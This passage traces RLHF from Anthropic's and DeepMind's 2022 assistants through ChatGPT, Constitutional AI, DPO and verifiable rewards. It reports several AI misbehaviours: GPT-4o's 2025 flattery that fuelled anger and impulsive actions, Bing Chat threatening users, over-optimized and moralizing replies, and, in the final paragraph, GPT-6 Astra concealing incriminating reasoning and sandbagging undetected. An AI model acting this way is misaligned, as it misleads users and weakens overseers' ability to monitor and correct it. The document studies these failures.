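A reward model becomes unreliable at high scores partly because its training data contains few answers that good. To address this, Anthropic had raters compare answers from its best current assistant, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant from scratch. It repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. Since RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, Anthropic had raters talk to several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

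The new comparisons were harder to predict, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on replies from the starting model, 70% on the best-of-16 replies and 67% on replies from the retrained assistants.

Raters clearly preferred the retrained assistants, but these had also been trained on more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two assistants trained only for helpfulness. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the first source, and the other used the same number drawn equally from all three. Raters preferred the second. This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful for training, but it does not isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage. The raters may also have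 improved during the project.

### An alignment bonus for large models

Like GPT-3, Anthropic's smaller models showed an alignment tax, and theirs was severe. Across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on average after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did. Bai and colleagues call the gain an "alignment bonus". The exception was TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, on which these larger models did worse.

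Size alone cannot explain why the two laboratories got different results, because OpenAI's losses occurred in a 175-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, a test that both used, Anthropic's large models improved without the added pretraining text that OpenAI had needed. The laboratories used different starting models, data and question formats. For example, Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Its feedback data also consisted almost entirely of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have suited the larger models better.

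Anthropic saw the same split in programming. RLHF made the smaller models' Python code worse but improved the larger models' code, even though the raters' conversations contained hardly any code. The gain was modest, and a prompt with a couple of worked examples improved the largest model's code slightly more than RLHF did.

To test the assistant's everyday usefulness, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal replies. Raters preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, since many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and few resembled things a person would really need help with.

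### The polished wrong answer

In one test, Anthropic's reward model scored a wrong answer about how American presidential elections work much higher than an admission of ignorance. The better answer was "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer," with a suggestion to use Google. The wrong one claimed to have looked the subject up on a government website and gave a fluent account of the Electoral College, with 270 electors and about 250 votes needed to win. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

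This was the reward model's worst mistake on a set of comparisons designed to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly on 86% of them. In each of the three it got wrong with the most confidence, one answer admitted ignorance and the other was impressive but misleading. Anthropic's researchers had written the election answers, whereas the reward model had learned only from text written by models, so the example may exaggerate how often this would happen in training. But the raters made similar mistakes. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which they could have checked by clicking.

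Bai and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not focus on honesty because they expected other techniques to produce it better than human feedback alone. Their assistant did improve on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, and they attributed this partly to their instructions to raters. They expected such gains to run out, because raters stop penalising errors that are subtle enough.

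### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) described the aim as an assistant that is "helpful, correct, and harmless". Replacing "honest" with "correct" narrowed the goal to something raters could at least partly check.

DeepMind defined the goal more closely with 23 rules, which it wrote after studying earlier work on harmful language and consulting experts. The rules forbade threats, insults and claims to be a person, among other things. DeepMind then had participants try to trick Sparrow into breaking one rule at a time, and had raters judge whether it had.

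Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged a single general rule against harm (0.53 versus 0.37, where 1 is complete agreement). The specific rules also made faults easier to trace. DeepMind could see which rule Sparrow tended to break, whereas a low score from Anthropic's reward model could mean that a reply was rude, dangerous or merely unhelpful.

DeepMind trained two reward models. The preference model learned which replies participants liked best. The rule model took the text of a rule along with the conversation and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken it, so one model could cover all 23 rules. For reinforcement learning, DeepMind put the two kinds of score on a common scale and added them, with small adjustments that favoured short replies and valid search queries. A high preference score could therefore offset some risk of breaking a rule.

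DeepMind also used the scores to choose Sparrow's replies to users. Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, four of them with evidence from a web search, and sent the one that scored highest on preference and rules combined.

### Evidence and results

Sparrow could search Google and show a passage from a web page beside its reply. During training, participants chose among several replies to the same message, some with evidence and some without. The preference model could learn from these choices when a reply needed support, and participants could check replies against the evidence as well as their own knowledge. For example, a false account of the Electoral College would be less convincing next to a page giving the right numbers.

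When participants asked factual questions, they judged Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time. This is a weaker standard than truth, because a cited page can be wrong and a quoted passage can mislead out of context. DeepMind chose it because even experts find it difficult to verify such answers. It acknowledged that Sparrow still sometimes invented facts.

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind's original dialogue model, which had only a prompt to guide it, broke rules roughly three times as often. The 8% applies only to the rules DeepMind had written and to attacks by paid participants with limited time, so it is not an estimate of how often Sparrow would cause harm in public use.

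Training also made Sparrow more biased than the model it started from on standard tests for stereotypes. Such a test might ask whether a grandfather or his grandson is the forgetful one, without giving enough information to tell. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but a rater who checks one conversation for violations can easily miss a tendency that appears only across hundreds of answers. Anthropic had seen a similar limit with its assistant, which spoke more warmly of every racial and religious group after RLHF but still associated gender with occupation much as the model had before training.

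### Who writes the rules, and what became of Sparrow

Neither laboratory thought it had settled how an assistant should behave. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could collect preference data for everyone to use, and Anthropic published its own helpfulness comparisons. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, said that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only ones deciding the rules. He expected a later version to need many more rules, with a few general principles above detailed guidance for particular cases.

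Irving also told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". ChatGPT's success seemed to change the company's plans. The Independent reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told *Time* magazine that Sparrow might go into a private beta in 2023. A wider release was still expected that March, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, and Google instead launched another chatbot, Bard, the same month.

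## How RLHF became standard in commercial assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", so quietly that many of its employees didn't notice. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

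Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and the company announced Bard in February 2023. Anthropic had trained a first version of its assistant, Claude, in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Google and Anthropic had working chatbots before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success mainly affected the timing of their releases.

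### Training, format and price

OpenAI's researchers couldn't fully explain ChatGPT's success. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), an interview with four of them for MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of the earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable".

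Much of ChatGPT's success came from its chat format and price. The API was a paid service for developers, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT for free and correct a misunderstanding in the next message. Price probably still matters, since roughly eleven in twelve weekly users paid nothing in December 2026. But a free chat interface was not enough on its own, as Meta's BlenderBot 3, released free to Americans in August 2022, was far less successful. BlenderBot 3 also had a weaker underlying model, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training.

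The effect of RLHF is harder to isolate. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that adding conversational data had "a big positive impact". But OpenAI used conversations for both supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, so the gain could have come from either. The modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 suggest that good example conversations alone might have produced a fairly similar chatbot.

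RLHF may have mattered more for preventing bad replies than for improving good ones. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT "automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences. A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to worry about its worst replies, which average scores on ordinary tasks barely reflect. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft had not disclosed how the chatbot was trained, but some observers guessed that it had skipped RLHF and took the episode as proof of RLHF's commercial value. Poor supervised data could have caused the same behaviour.

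Most likely, RLHF helped make ChatGPT presentable enough to release, while the product's format and price led to its wide use. Releasing a version with only supervised training would have settled the question, but OpenAI never did so.

### What the companies disclosed in 2023

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said the company had fine-tuned the model with RLHF, but gave no details of the training data or method, citing competition and safety. It also showed that RLHF had little effect on the model's knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

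Post-training also damaged the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from under 1 percentage point to about 7. Askell and colleagues had included calibration in their definition of honesty, so on this measure the post-trained model was less honest than its base model.

Meta disclosed far more about Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. It collected about 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic used in 2022. Raters also marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta trained the reward models to put a wider gap between the scores of answers that differed clearly.

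Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model had difficulty scoring both. It used the safety score when a prompt came from its safety data or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Unlike Sparrow's combined score, this rule prevented a reply's appeal from offsetting a low safety score.

Google's December 2023 report on Gemini described supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and RLHF, but omitted the number of preference comparisons used. A year after ChatGPT's launch, all the leading American developers were using some form of RLHF, and most had stopped publishing the details outsiders needed to compare their versions.

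### Written principles in place of raters

Anthropic changed the source of the feedback with Constitutional AI, a two-stage method it published in December 2022. A model judges answers by 16 principles that Anthropic wrote.

The supervised stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. It answers a red-teaming prompt, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. These provide the good responses to harmful requests that Anthropic's earlier red-teaming data lacked.

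In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model uses a principle to choose between them. These choices are used to train the reward model. Anthropic combined about 183,000 of these machine judgments on harmlessness with 135,000 human judgments on helpfulness, so human raters still supplied a large part of the data.

The resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained on human judgments alone, and it usually explained its objections instead of evading the question. AI feedback costs much less, and a developer can revise a principle without hiring raters again. But the principles are short and a model has to interpret them, so it can repeat the same mistake in thousands of comparisons, whereas different raters make different mistakes. The assistant could also still be over-optimized. When Anthropic trained it too long, it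 answered most red-teaming prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

OpenAI used a similar idea to train GPT-4. It gave a GPT-4 classifier a written rubric for proper and improper refusals, and added the classifier's output to the reward.

### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, keeps the comparisons but removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes DPO as "directly adjusting the language model's parameters" from the comparisons.

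It starts from Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives

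$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. The difference between these changes is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 1. This corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer, the same as if a reward model had scored it one point higher than the rejected one.

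DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and ordinary training code, and Meta chose it over PPO for Llama 3 in 2024. Basic DPO never samples new answers during training, so it cannot find and correct faults that appear only as the model changes. Its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. The probability then moves to answers that no rater has seen.

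### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check a model's output by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against its tests, so there is no need to predict a preference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, calls training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and places it after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

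The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach prominent in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model at each point in training.

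Verifiable rewards are appealing because a correct check is free of the shortcuts that human raters take. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, gives this as the reason for choosing them over RLHF. Every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous check, so JetBrains did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The approach does not work for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful.

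Developers can use both kinds of reward in turn. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three are almost entirely mathematics, puzzles and code. The last is a short RLHF phase for chat and style, whereas RLHF was the main part of InstructGPT's post-training.

The 2026 documents for the largest assistants contain less information about RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not mention human preference data in its account of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, lists interactions with ChatGPT users and data made by OpenAI and its vendors, including material from experienced professionals. Preference ratings could fall under either heading, so OpenAI may well still use them. Anthropic's May 2025 system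 card for Claude 4 lists human feedback as a training method, along with Constitutional AI and training for particular character traits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's most public failure with preference training came from a routine update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the model flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

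By then OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and compliance with the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI concluded that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

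As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the user ratings have a weight of $w$, the totals are $1.0 + 0.2w$ and $0.7 + 0.9w$. The candid answer scores higher when $w$ is below about 0.43, and the flattering one scores higher above that. A small change in weight can therefore reverse which answer training rewards, even if no single signal strongly favours flattery.

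OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because they relied on user approval, as its training had. Before release, the company offered the model to a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Those users liked the update. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

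Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI judges a finished model. Its explanation of the cause is an early assessment, because it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

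In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on ratings like these would score sycophantic replies higher.

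The experiments did not train a model on the ratings, so they do not show how much sycophancy the training itself causes. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that large models tended to repeat a user's stated political views even before RLHF, and that RLHF did not remove this tendency. A 2023 follow-up found that some kinds of sycophancy were already present at the start of reinforcement learning and grew during it. Preference training seems to amplify a tendency that models partly learn from human text.

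Developers can reduce sycophancy but may overshoot. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning ones that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

### Did the research help safety?

RLHF began partly as safety research, and its commercial success started an argument about whether that research had done more harm than good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes RLHF's use as an alignment strategy from its use as an engineering tool, and calls for closer study of how the two relate.

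Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in January 2023. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards those they rate highly. Before 2017, many researchers thought this too expensive to be practical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as a system that behaves well only until it can overpower its overseers. He argued that making the basic method work would let researchers study those problems in real systems and build better forms of oversight on top of it.

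Christiano wanted researchers working on RLHF to show that their work addressed an important failure, for example by getting models to answer correctly in areas where people cannot judge the answers. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF improves alignment. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having models debate each other in front of a human judge, to work on much smaller models than they did, and he conceded that researchers could perhaps have waited for larger models and lost little.

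Christiano's critics replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. They argued that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought perhaps $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and they credited RLHF with at least half of this effect. Christiano thought that imitation training would have worked nearly as well, and that people had underestimated language models for so long that some product was bound to surprise them. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while one critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates rest mostly on judgment.

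Much of the disagreement is about whether someone else would have developed RLHF for chatbots anyway. Christiano thought so, and pointed to Schulman's team at OpenAI, which had the skills and wanted to build useful products. Critics answered that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety, and that Anthropic's staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is not clear evidence of independent development either, since Geoffrey Irving had worked on RLHF at OpenAI before he joined DeepMind. Meta's rapid adoption of RLHF in 2023 shows that a rich company could copy the method once others had published it and proved its value, which is easier than inventing it.

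Later developments partly support both sides. Constitutional AI kept RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning but replaced some of the human judges with an AI model, the kind of extension Christiano had hoped for. It also went straight into a commercial product. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards later produced large gains in reasoning without human preferences, so RLHF was not the only route to more valuable models, but by then companies had already been racing for two years.

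Christiano's warning against equating better training with better alignment has held up well. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to.
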